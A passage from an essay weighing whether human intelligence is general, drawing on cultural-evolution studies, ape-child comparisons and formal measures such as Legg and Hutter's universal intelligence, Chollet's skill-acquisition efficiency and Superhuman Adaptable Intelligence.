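Pinker rejects that conclusion but thinks the puzzle deserves an answer. He first argues that hunting and gathering take far more thought than Wallace supposed. Almost everything people eat is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving too, over many generations. People can do it within a lifetime by working out what causes what and by cooperating. Pinker calls this way of life the *cognitive niche*, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

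One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. A cloud of a particular insect shows that a burrow is in use. The hunters burn material from old termite nests at one entrance, see where else smoke comes out, and seal those holes with earth. Then they listen at the ground for the animal and dig. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes in the wrong places, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig.

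The second part of the answer is that people extend this kind of reasoning to abstract subjects by *metaphorical abstraction*. In English, a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, and a traffic light can go from green to red. The logic carries over too. If something has moved from one place to another, it is now in the second place and no longer in the first. Likewise, if Michael has given Lisa a book, she now has it and he doesn't. Pinker thinks people similarly use their understanding of pushes and pulls to reason about causes in general, and can combine such ideas into the complicated ones science needs.

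Pinker argues that these phrases are more than memorised idioms, because children come up with their own, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", and because a task about space can interfere with thinking about time. This is decent evidence that the mind connects space and time. It is much weaker evidence that scientists make discoveries this way, although Pinker also cites research on the history and teaching of science.

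He denies that science comes naturally to anyone. In most times and places, people's exact arithmetic stopped at "one", "two" and "many", and untrained ideas about motion resemble a medieval theory more than Newton's. But he says everyone can learn the components of modern knowledge once somebody has invented them.

If Pinker is right, the second premise is true but a little misleading. Brains didn't evolve to build aircraft, but they did evolve to work out causes, and aircraft designers rely on that ability. Building aircraft is then a bit like catching frisbees, which relies on an ability that evolved for catching birds, though reasoning about causes is useful in far more situations. LeCun could reply that metaphors work only for subjects that share a logical structure with something familiar, and Pinker doesn't show that every subject does.

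### Explorers who starved

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think Pinker gives individual reasoning too much credit. They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where average winter temperatures are between −25 and −35 °C. To survive, you would need clothes made from caribou skins and sewn with sinew, ideally from animals killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. You would also need a snow house, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon with a detachable head. You would have to find seals' breathing holes and wait beside one in the dark without moving, sometimes for hours. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

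In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships and three years' food to find the Northwest Passage. According to Boyd in *Culture*, ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had been living there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and all his men survived.

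The comparison isn't entirely fair to Franklin's men. Amundsen had only six companions, while 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned their ships in 1848. An island that fed small groups of expert hunters might not have fed 105 more people, however well they hunted. Scurvy had probably weakened Franklin's men too, and lead from their tinned food may have as well.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. The survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group remembered these tools but couldn't make them, even though they needed them to hunt caribou and spear the plentiful fish in local streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island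 arrived around 1862 with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, so they probably hadn't lacked materials or motivation.

People are therefore much worse at inventing useful things from scratch than the argument from invention suggests. They depend on *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the keel on Greenland kayaks. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, copying the rudders on European ships, so that he could fire a gun without veering off course. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made poor copies and, embarrassed, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Other hunters then improved the design over the next 50 years.

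Still, Amundsen learned in two winters much of what the Netsilik had taken centuries to develop. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn, there is no obvious reason to exclude learning from other people. Boyd and colleagues' evidence counts heavily against the idea that a person alone could master any environment, but it also suggests that a person with good teachers could master many.

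### The wheel experiment

Pinker and Boyd disagree about how much people need to understand the tools they improve. Pinker thinks somebody works out why a tool is good and shares that knowledge. Boyd and colleagues think people can keep whatever works and copy the most successful person, without anyone knowing why the tools work. Researchers in Lille, working with Boyd, published a test of this in 2019.

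The experiment used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that people could move towards the hub or away from it. The wheel rolls faster if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if they are off balance in the right direction. There were 14 chains of five people, and each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Before starting, everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two attempts and their speeds.

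The first people in the chains ended with wheels that took about 29 seconds on average, and the last people ended with wheels that took about 25. The best possible time was about 23. After their attempts, everyone answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first people averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last people 4.5, so the wheels had improved without any visible gain in understanding.

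In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels improve any faster. People who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to understand that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the questions were at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. People who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost marks for that reason alone. The Lyon team built its own wheel, wrote new questions without this option, and found that understanding did improve along the chains.

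*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. People's scores on the ten questions had no clear connection with the speed of their wheels. But their written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the questions were a poor test, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. The theories are also an imperfect test. Some of the improvement may be copying, because everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory.

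The Lille result is therefore less secure than it first seemed, although *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a later review, still cites work showing that culture can accumulate without accurate causal understanding. The Lille result also tells us little about aircraft. A wheel with four weights has few enough settings for people to improve it by small changes, and even the first people in the chains avoided most of the bad settings. The Wright brothers, by contrast, started from other people's work but also had to understand what was wrong with it. They tested some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901 because they had found that the published figures for lift were unreliable.

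### Apes and small children

If culture explains much of what humans have achieved, we still need to explain why humans developed aircraft and chimpanzees did not. One possibility is that humans are more intelligent than apes at everything. Another is that humans have a special talent for learning from one another, and that their other advantages follow from it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these ideas on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned much from school or books.

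The researchers gave the children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same 16 kinds of task. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had demonstrated. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical tasks right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape between 33 and 36 per cent. Chimpanzees did better than the children on some physical tasks, including the one with the stick.

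De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that humans had tested both the children and the apes, which puts apes at a disadvantage, especially in social tasks. The children also had a parent beside them, who might have given unintentional hints. Herrmann's team replied that the parents could have helped just as much with the physical tasks, and that the children were shyer with the experimenters than the apes were. The team also cited a study that found no difference between human and ape demonstrators, but no other study had compared them.

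Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, raise a more serious problem. The children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most of the apes had far less of this experience. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. This is a small sample, but it suggests that upbringing could explain part of the gap. Leavens and colleagues also object that such studies test apes in cages and children outside them, but that applies less to this study because, as Haun (2016) notes, it put a barrier in front of the children too.

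Age also complicates the physical results. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, and many were adults. If a child of two and a half already equals them, an older child would probably do better even without much help from culture. The experiment is good evidence that the gap between human and ape abilities varies from one kind of task to another, but it doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning.

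If Herrmann and colleagues are right that the main difference between humans and other apes is a specialised talent for learning from others, that would support LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. But this talent is an unusual specialisation, because it lets someone learn anything that other people know, whether about seals or tax law.

It is also unclear whether only humans can learn things they would never have discovered alone. Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of other species building up such knowledge. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, since published in *Nature*, reports that some bees learned from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that none had opened without help. But people had to train the first bees, and the others didn't improve the method.

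### People on the Moon

In his 2017 essay calling general intelligence a myth, Chollet wrote that human intelligence is mostly "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", as Crivello quotes him in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He thought a person alone is a bipedal ape and "pretty much useless". He argued that even a scientist who makes a breakthrough depends on computers, colleagues, notation and centuries of earlier work, and may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip.

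Yudkowsky replied, in the article that MIRI published, that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". But a person alone can't walk on the Moon either. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and without a spacesuit an astronaut would lose consciousness within about 15 seconds. Chollet could therefore credit the Moon landings to civilisation rather than to individual intelligence.

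Yudkowsky's better answer is that civilisation had no outside teacher. He compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. Human brains produced everything in culture, while octopuses living in the same world produced nothing similar. Chollet could reply that civilisation took a very long time to develop. People whose behaviour seems fully modern were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, and their descendants had no writing, let alone physics, for most of the time since then.

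Chollet also mentions children who grow up without human company and never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky points out that the visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light either, and nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Evolution can make a brain's development depend on anything that is always present, which for human children includes other people.

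Crivello objects that individuals advance knowledge, and that it takes only one Einstein or one Darwin to change what everyone else can know. Darwin is an awkward example, because Wallace independently came up with natural selection about twenty years after Darwin did, but before Darwin had published it. Both men had read Thomas Malthus on population, and both had travelled widely and collected animals. The idea seems to have needed both an exceptional mind and a culture that already contained most of its parts.

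One way to separate the contributions of the brain and culture is to hold one constant and vary the other. A baby adopted from a family of hunter-gatherers into a family of engineers can grow up to be an engineer, so very similar brains can produce very different abilities. But researchers have also raised several apes in human homes, and none learned to talk or read a book, so culture can't produce these abilities in just any brain. The individual human brain seems general in one sense, since the same baby could have learned any of thousands of languages, crafts and professions, although people have already shaped all of these to suit human learners.

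### Reading with an old brain

Reading is an example of this shaping. It is too recent to have evolved, yet in practised readers a small patch of visual cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere, responds strongly to written words. This patch is in almost the same place whether they read English, Hebrew or Chinese.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed an explanation in 2007 they called *neuronal recycling*. They think learning to read takes over circuits that evolved to recognise objects, and that these circuits keep some of their old tendencies. One is to treat mirror images as the same thing, which is useful for recognising a tiger because it is equally dangerous from the left or the right. But it makes b and d harder to tell apart, and many young children confuse the two or write letters backwards.

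Hassabis could claim this as a success for generality, because a circuit for recognising objects learned to do something no ancestor had done. LeCun could answer that writing also changed to suit the circuit. In 2006, Mark Changizi and his colleagues compared about 100 writing systems and found that the most common ways for strokes to meet, such as in a T or an L, are also common ways for the edges of objects to meet in natural scenes. A cheap scanner can instantly read a barcode, which is another kind of writing, but people find it so hard that manufacturers print the digits underneath.

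Reading shows that the brain can do more than it evolved to do, but people also kept the kinds of writing that their brains could handle. If they also kept whole fields of knowledge for that reason, a list of human achievements would make the brain look more general than it is.

### Fields that people never entered

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who catches fish in a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. A list of human achievements might mislead us in a similar way, because it leaves out the fields where people tried and failed and the fields that nobody thought of entering.

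The first problem is easier to deal with, because someone can list the questions before knowing which ones people will answer. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. Nobody knew which ones people could solve, and by the end of the century mathematicians had fully or partly settled most of them. So the success of mathematics isn't just a result of forgetting the failures. But Hilbert could include only problems he could state and that seemed worth attempting, so his list doesn't help with fields nobody had thought of.

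People who live with such a gap may not notice it. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People at the time accepted hot summers without feeling that they were missing a way to cool their houses. In this case people later found what was missing, as they did with the theories that scientists had failed to think of, but a permanent gap might feel the same.

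A field that people have entered but can't master may look different. Seismologists have studied earthquakes for more than a century and still can't reliably predict the day, place and size of the next large one. They know about this failure, whether or not the human mind is what limits them.

People may also fail without noticing. Astrology had experts, textbooks and satisfied customers for more than two thousand years. Boyd and colleagues help explain how. People who copy practices they don't understand can learn to make excellent harpoons, but they can also adopt useless or harmful beliefs. People working in a failed field could therefore believe it was thriving unless they tested its predictions against independent evidence.

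Quantum physics passes that kind of test and is also the best reply to the worry about fields nobody thought of. Physicists took up the subject because their late nineteenth-century measurements of light from hot objects and glowing hydrogen didn't fit the physics they knew, not because the subject suited them. Over the next few decades, the measurements led them to a theory of things no hunter-gatherer had to deal with, such as single electrons. The theory's prediction of how strongly an electron behaves like a magnet now agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion. If human thought worked only on problems like those our ancestors faced, it should have failed long before now.

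It did break down in one respect, because Pinker's metaphors from everyday life are unreliable in quantum mechanics. An electron's "spin" isn't the turning of a little ball, and physicists still disagree over what the theory implies about the world. As with superposition, they relied on equations and experiments where their intuitions failed.

LeCun could still say that physicists had a path to quantum mechanics. Their experiments gave odd results, and mathematicians had already developed much of what they needed to describe them. If no such path leads to some part of reality, people will never understand that part or know that they have missed it. The theory is also simplest where physicists did best. They can solve its basic equation exactly for hydrogen, which has one electron, but they already need approximations for helium, which has two. Perhaps physics has gone so well partly because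 its laws are unusually simple.

These replies limit what anyone can conclude from human achievements without diminishing the achievements. Someone who has visited 60 countries has travelled widely whether the world has 200 countries or 200,000, but the visits don't show what share of the world they have seen. Similarly, aircraft and quantum physics show that people with a culture behind them can go far beyond hunting and gathering. They can't show what fraction of all possible fields people could master, which is what a large part of LeCun's case is about.

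## Defining generality by degree

Step 5 of the illusion claim is that "general intelligence" means only "human-level intelligence", because if nothing does well at every task, people who use the phrase can only be referring to themselves. But a comparison can make sense without a perfect example. A family doctor is more general than a heart surgeon, although neither can treat every illness. If one mind can be more general than another in a similar way, "general intelligence" has a meaning that doesn't depend on humans, and step 5 fails even if the first four steps succeed.

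### "Flat" and "general"

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed treating generality as a spectrum. He added that this generality was general only "in a limited sense", because he used human cognition as his reference frame. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission about human intelligence and call it "a contradiction of terms".

A number can't be prime in a limited sense, but a surface can be flat in one. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Unger argued that hardly anything is flat, because a flat surface has no bumps at all and real surfaces always have some. David Lewis replied in 1979 that the standard for "flat" shifts with the conversation, so someone who calls a road flat isn't denying that the tarmac is rough. Even Unger could agree that one surface is flatter than another, since it can be closer to having no bumps.

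"General", like "flat", seems to be a matter of degree. A store can be general without selling aircraft engines. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better, practical argument that the final goal of a whole field needs an accurate name, and that engineers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them. These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but they don't show that generality has no degrees.

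"Flat" also illustrates a difficulty, because two meaningful measures of flatness can rank the same surfaces in opposite orders. The Salar de Uyuni, a salt flat in Bolivia, is about 100 kilometres across, and its height varies by only about a metre. Relative to its width, it is a hundred times flatter than a one-metre tabletop with one-millimetre bumps. But the salt follows the curve of the Earth, so its middle is nearly 200 metres above a straight line between its edges. Measured against that line, the tabletop is about twice as flat as the salt.

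Anyone who ranks minds by generality similarly has to choose a range of tasks and decide how much each one counts. LeCun can fairly ask whether they chose a range that suits people.

### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to find a range that favours nobody. They started from ten definitions by psychologists, which they boiled down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

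Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only include environments where the rewards can't add up to more than 1.
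- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment of this kind, and Υ is the total.

The weights are unequal, so the no-free-lunch theorem for equally weighted problems doesn't apply. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. People who answer 10 are relying on simplicity, and Legg and Hutter want agents that do the same to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a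 motivation for the measure.

Suppose two agents are tested in two environments, chess and "Lamps", where an agent earns rewards by pressing the button under whichever lamp is lit. One agent is a chess specialist, and the other is a simple learner that notices which actions earn rewards. Suppose also that the shortest program for Lamps has 3 bits and the shortest for chess has 6 (real ones would be much longer).

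| | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Υ | | 0.041 | 0.114 |

The specialist's total is 0.2/8 + 1/64, or about 0.041, and the learner's is nearly three times as high. With equal weights, the specialist would have scored higher, averaging 0.6 to the learner's 0.5. Legg and Hutter similarly compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. They rank the basic program higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

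Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. They noted that much of the brain processes signals from the human senses and is therefore "quite specialised", and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better. This supports LeCun more than the passage that Goldfeder and colleagues cite. That passage describes the practice of calling a machine intelligent because it resembles a person as "far too limited". Goldfeder and colleagues apply the phrase to human intelligence itself, and give this as Legg and Hutter's reason for preferring the term "universal".

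Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the measure because no finite system could do well in such a vast set of environments. This objection matters less for using the measure as a scale than for building a system with a perfect score, since physicists measure temperature from absolute zero although nothing can reach it. A more serious practical problem is that no program can calculate K exactly, so any actual test has to approximate it.

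### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. If that machine has a built-in command for chess but no easy way to describe lamps, chess might take 2 bits and Lamps 6. The specialist would then score 0.2/64 + 1/4, or about 0.253, and the learner 0.039, so their ranking would reverse even though neither agent's behavior had changed.

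Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, although changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for very capable agents, and found that the ranking of their simple example agents wasn't very sensitive to it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, in the worst case, the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. In the paper's example environment, one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward. A reference machine can give this one environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of what else the agents can do.

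The same method can overturn almost any ranking. On a given reference machine, the highest possible score belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the best expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that another machine gives the same agent a score close to zero. They also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

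A rule that excludes such machines as contrived is hard to find. The heaven-and-hell machine needs only a modest change to an ordinary one. Nearly all the short programs must run that environment, and all the others must be about ten bits longer, which lowers their weight by a factor of roughly 1,000 (2^10). Someone could require a short translator between the chosen machine's programs and an ordinary machine's, but they would then have to say which machine is ordinary. Markus Müller tried to settle this in 2010 by ranking machines according to how easily other machines could simulate them. Leike and Hutter report that his method has no stable solution.

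Generality could also be defined without weights, by counting one agent as more general than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is more general than another in this sense over all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, then for each of them some environment leads both to the point where they first diverge and from then on rewards only that agent. The test seldom ranks agents on shorter lists of tasks either. A person who can learn a hundred board games would not count as more general than Deep Blue, because Deep Blue would win at chess.

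This result is just as much a problem for LeCun, though he might see it as proof that nobody can say how general people are except by human standards. If human behaviour is computable, as Hassabis believes, then some reference machine gives people a nearly perfect score. The claim that humans are specialised across all computable tasks therefore depends on a choice of weights as much as the claim that they are general does. LeCun's counting argument makes such a choice by giving every Boolean function equal weight.

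So we can choose a range of tasks without looking at what humans are good at, but every choice favours some agents over others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit by treating the measure as depending on both the agent and the weights. Some comparisons are still fairly safe. If the simple learner scores higher than Deep Blue on every reference machine that anyone had an independent reason to use, it would be unreasonable to deny that the learner is more general just because someone could build a machine on which Deep Blue scores higher.

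### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet rejects the search for a neutral standard and calls a human frame of reference "necessary", arguing that people can currently make meaningful assessments only of human-relevant tasks. That seems too strong, since researchers could generate random environments by computer and test people, animals and programs in them, as Legg and Hutter suggest for machines. But his definition also has the advantage of measuring learning separately from skill.

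François Chollet thinks that engineers can produce skill at any single task by building in the solution or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

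Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knew about the solution before training, and *experience* is the useful new information it received during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is roughly the share of the solution missing from both the system's starting knowledge and the best solution to the training examples. All three are fractions of the information needed to solve the task. The system's score is the average over all the tasks in the range.

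Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 0.9, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task. A program with the whole solution built in has nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both zero, however well it performs.

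Someone still has to choose the tasks and assign a value to each. Chollet calls these values subjective and says that anyone measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks irrelevant to people. His measure makes these choices explicit, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding a neutral standard.

This also explains how he can call humans both highly specialised and capable of "extreme generalization". He compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved on the African savannah, yet people climb Everest, swim the Channel and play basketball. But they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. These facts are compatible because each concerns a different range of environments.

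His examples of mental limits are more specific. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four. People can easily describe and check these tasks, so they are better evidence of specialisation than tasks nobody can conceive of.

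*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC, the puzzle test Chollet designed to go with his definition, relies so heavily on one kind of abstract puzzle that it may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the test, though the definition would allow any mixture of tasks.

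Efficiency also differs from breadth. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that a more intelligent system by this definition can apply its intelligence to a broader range of skills. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose the range has ten equally valuable tasks. One system scores 1 on a single task and 0 on the other nine, while another scores 0.1 on all ten. Both average 0.1, yet most people would call only the second general.

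### Separating generality from capability

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem by measuring both capability and generality. Capability is how much an agent can do, while generality depends on how its successes are distributed over easy and hard tasks. An agent with limited resources can't succeed at everything, so the paper counts it as fully general if it succeeds at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

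Imagine tasks of every difficulty from 0 to 10, and three agents:

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Cat | Everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 |

Capability here is the area under a graph of the agent's success rate against task difficulty. Spread is the standard deviation of the difficulties at which the success rate drops, and a smaller spread means greater generality. Ann's success rate drops from 100% to zero at difficulty 5, so her spread is 0. Ben's is 50% from the start and drops to zero at difficulty 10. Half of his drop is therefore at 0 and half at 10, so his spread is 5. Ann and Ben both have a capability of 5, but Ann is more general. Cat is as general as Ann and twice as capable.

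Dhar and colleagues give a version of the formula that measures how widely an agent's successes are spread over the difficulties. On that version, Ann's spread is about 3.2, Ben's 6.5 and Cat's 9.1. Cat would be less general than Ben, although she solves every task he solves and many more. An agent shouldn't lose generality by learning to do harder things, so it seems better to measure the spread of the drops instead.

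This approach answers the counting argument well. A typical function of a million nerve fibres has no short description, so it is extraordinarily difficult by any reasonable measure. Failing to learn it limits a person's capability but doesn't count against their generality. Unlike the g factor, this approach's measures of generality don't depend on differences between people.

Someone still has to decide how difficult each task is. If a task is difficult when most people fail it, people will look general almost by definition. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, which is less circular. But if those resources are a computer's, reciting ten thousand digits backwards is trivial and recognising a friend across a crowded street is hard. People would then fail at many easy tasks and succeed at many hard ones, much as Ben does. LeCun could say that this is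 what he means by specialised. Hassabis could reply that measuring difficulty by a computer's resources isn't neutral either, as Moravec's paradox suggests.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring SAI by how fast a system learns new skills and tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they reject the label "general" and don't want human performance as the benchmark.

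SAI covers a wide range of tasks, including everything people can do, from surgery to stand-up comedy, and some things they can't. If general intelligence is the ability to learn or perform well across a wide range of tasks, a system with SAI would have far more of it than any person. It still wouldn't be general over everything computable, but neither would any other system, so "general" in the paper's strict sense applies to nothing.

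Goldfeder and colleagues might also object that SAI is about specialisation, since they want one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. But a single learning system could produce both specialists, so specialised skills are compatible with a very general way of acquiring them. Chollet's theory separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces for each task, much as children from the same school can become plumbers or pharmacists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to need several kinds of architecture, but together these could still cover a wide range of tasks.

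The SAI paper acknowledges that it doesn't precisely define "utility", which decides which tasks count, and says the choice of definition is largely independent of its argument. But the choice can change how systems rank on its measure. Suppose one system learns a protein-folding task in 1 hour and a laundry-folding task in 100, while another takes 20 hours for each. If the tasks count equally, the first system averages 50.5 hours and the second 20, so the second adapts faster. If protein folding counts nine times as much, the first averages 10.9 hours and adapts faster. Utility has the same role as Legg and Hutter's weights and Chollet's task values, and without a definition of it, nobody can say which of the two systems has more SAI.

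Speed alone is also easier to game than Chollet's measure. A system that already contains the solution to a supposedly new task will seem to learn it instantly. Subtracting what the system knew beforehand would fix this, but it would make the speed measure even more like Chollet's.

SAI therefore also treats generality as a matter of degree, under another name. The important difference is that it gives weight to useful tasks no human can do, so a system could score higher than people by doing a wider range of tasks, as well as by doing human tasks better. That is a sensible goal for engineers, and it doesn't require the claim that human intelligence isn't general.

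### Human-based definitions

Other researchers openly accept the human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition compares a machine with a well-educated adult, divide human thinking into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and average a machine's results into one score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 58 per cent.

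Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets great strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another, such as GPT-5's score of zero at storing new long-term memories. Stricter averages give weaknesses more weight. For two abilities scored at 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati's measure averages over a range of such means, which lowers GPT-4's score to 7 per cent and GPT-5's to 24 per cent.

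The idea is reasonable, but a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16 per cent, but it would roughly double if that tiny number were a thousand times larger. The more important limit here is that both scores give the well-educated adult 100 per cent by definition, so neither can show whether that adult is general or specialised.

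Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that a machine can be general without being able to do everything, since no individual person can do everything either. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this circular, because it takes for granted that people are general. It isn't circular if Chen and his co-authors are only explaining how they use "general", just as someone might explain "tall" by pointing to a giraffe. But then calling humans general adds no information about them. Step 5 holds for definitions based only on the human example, but not for Legg and Hutter's measure, which doesn't mention humans.

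### The dispute without the word "general"

In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal, in which the two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. William James gave a famous example of a merely verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. If they stop using "go round" and say instead that he passes to the squirrel's north, east, south and west but never behind its back, they have nothing left to disagree about.

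Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". They agree that no finite mind does well at every computable task, and that people are much better at some tasks than others. They also agree that people can learn many things their ancestors never did, and that machines could one day match people at everything people do. Whether to call a brain general because it could follow any program, given unlimited paper, is mostly a choice of words.

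But several questions remain:

- **Are there useful tasks that people could never learn, however much time, teaching and equipment they had?** LeCun's talk of blind spots suggests that there are. Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable suggests that there aren't, or at least that they would be rare.
- **How steeply does human ability fall off outside the problems that mattered in evolution?** Both sides expect some decline. Goldfeder and colleagues think people are simply incapable of reaching a high level at many unfamiliar tasks, while Hassabis is more impressed by how far people have got with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.
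- **Do people learn mainly with methods that would suit almost any orderly environment, or with a collection of abilities that suit particular ones?** Goldfeder and colleagues favour the collection. Hassabis compares the brain to a machine that can learn anything.
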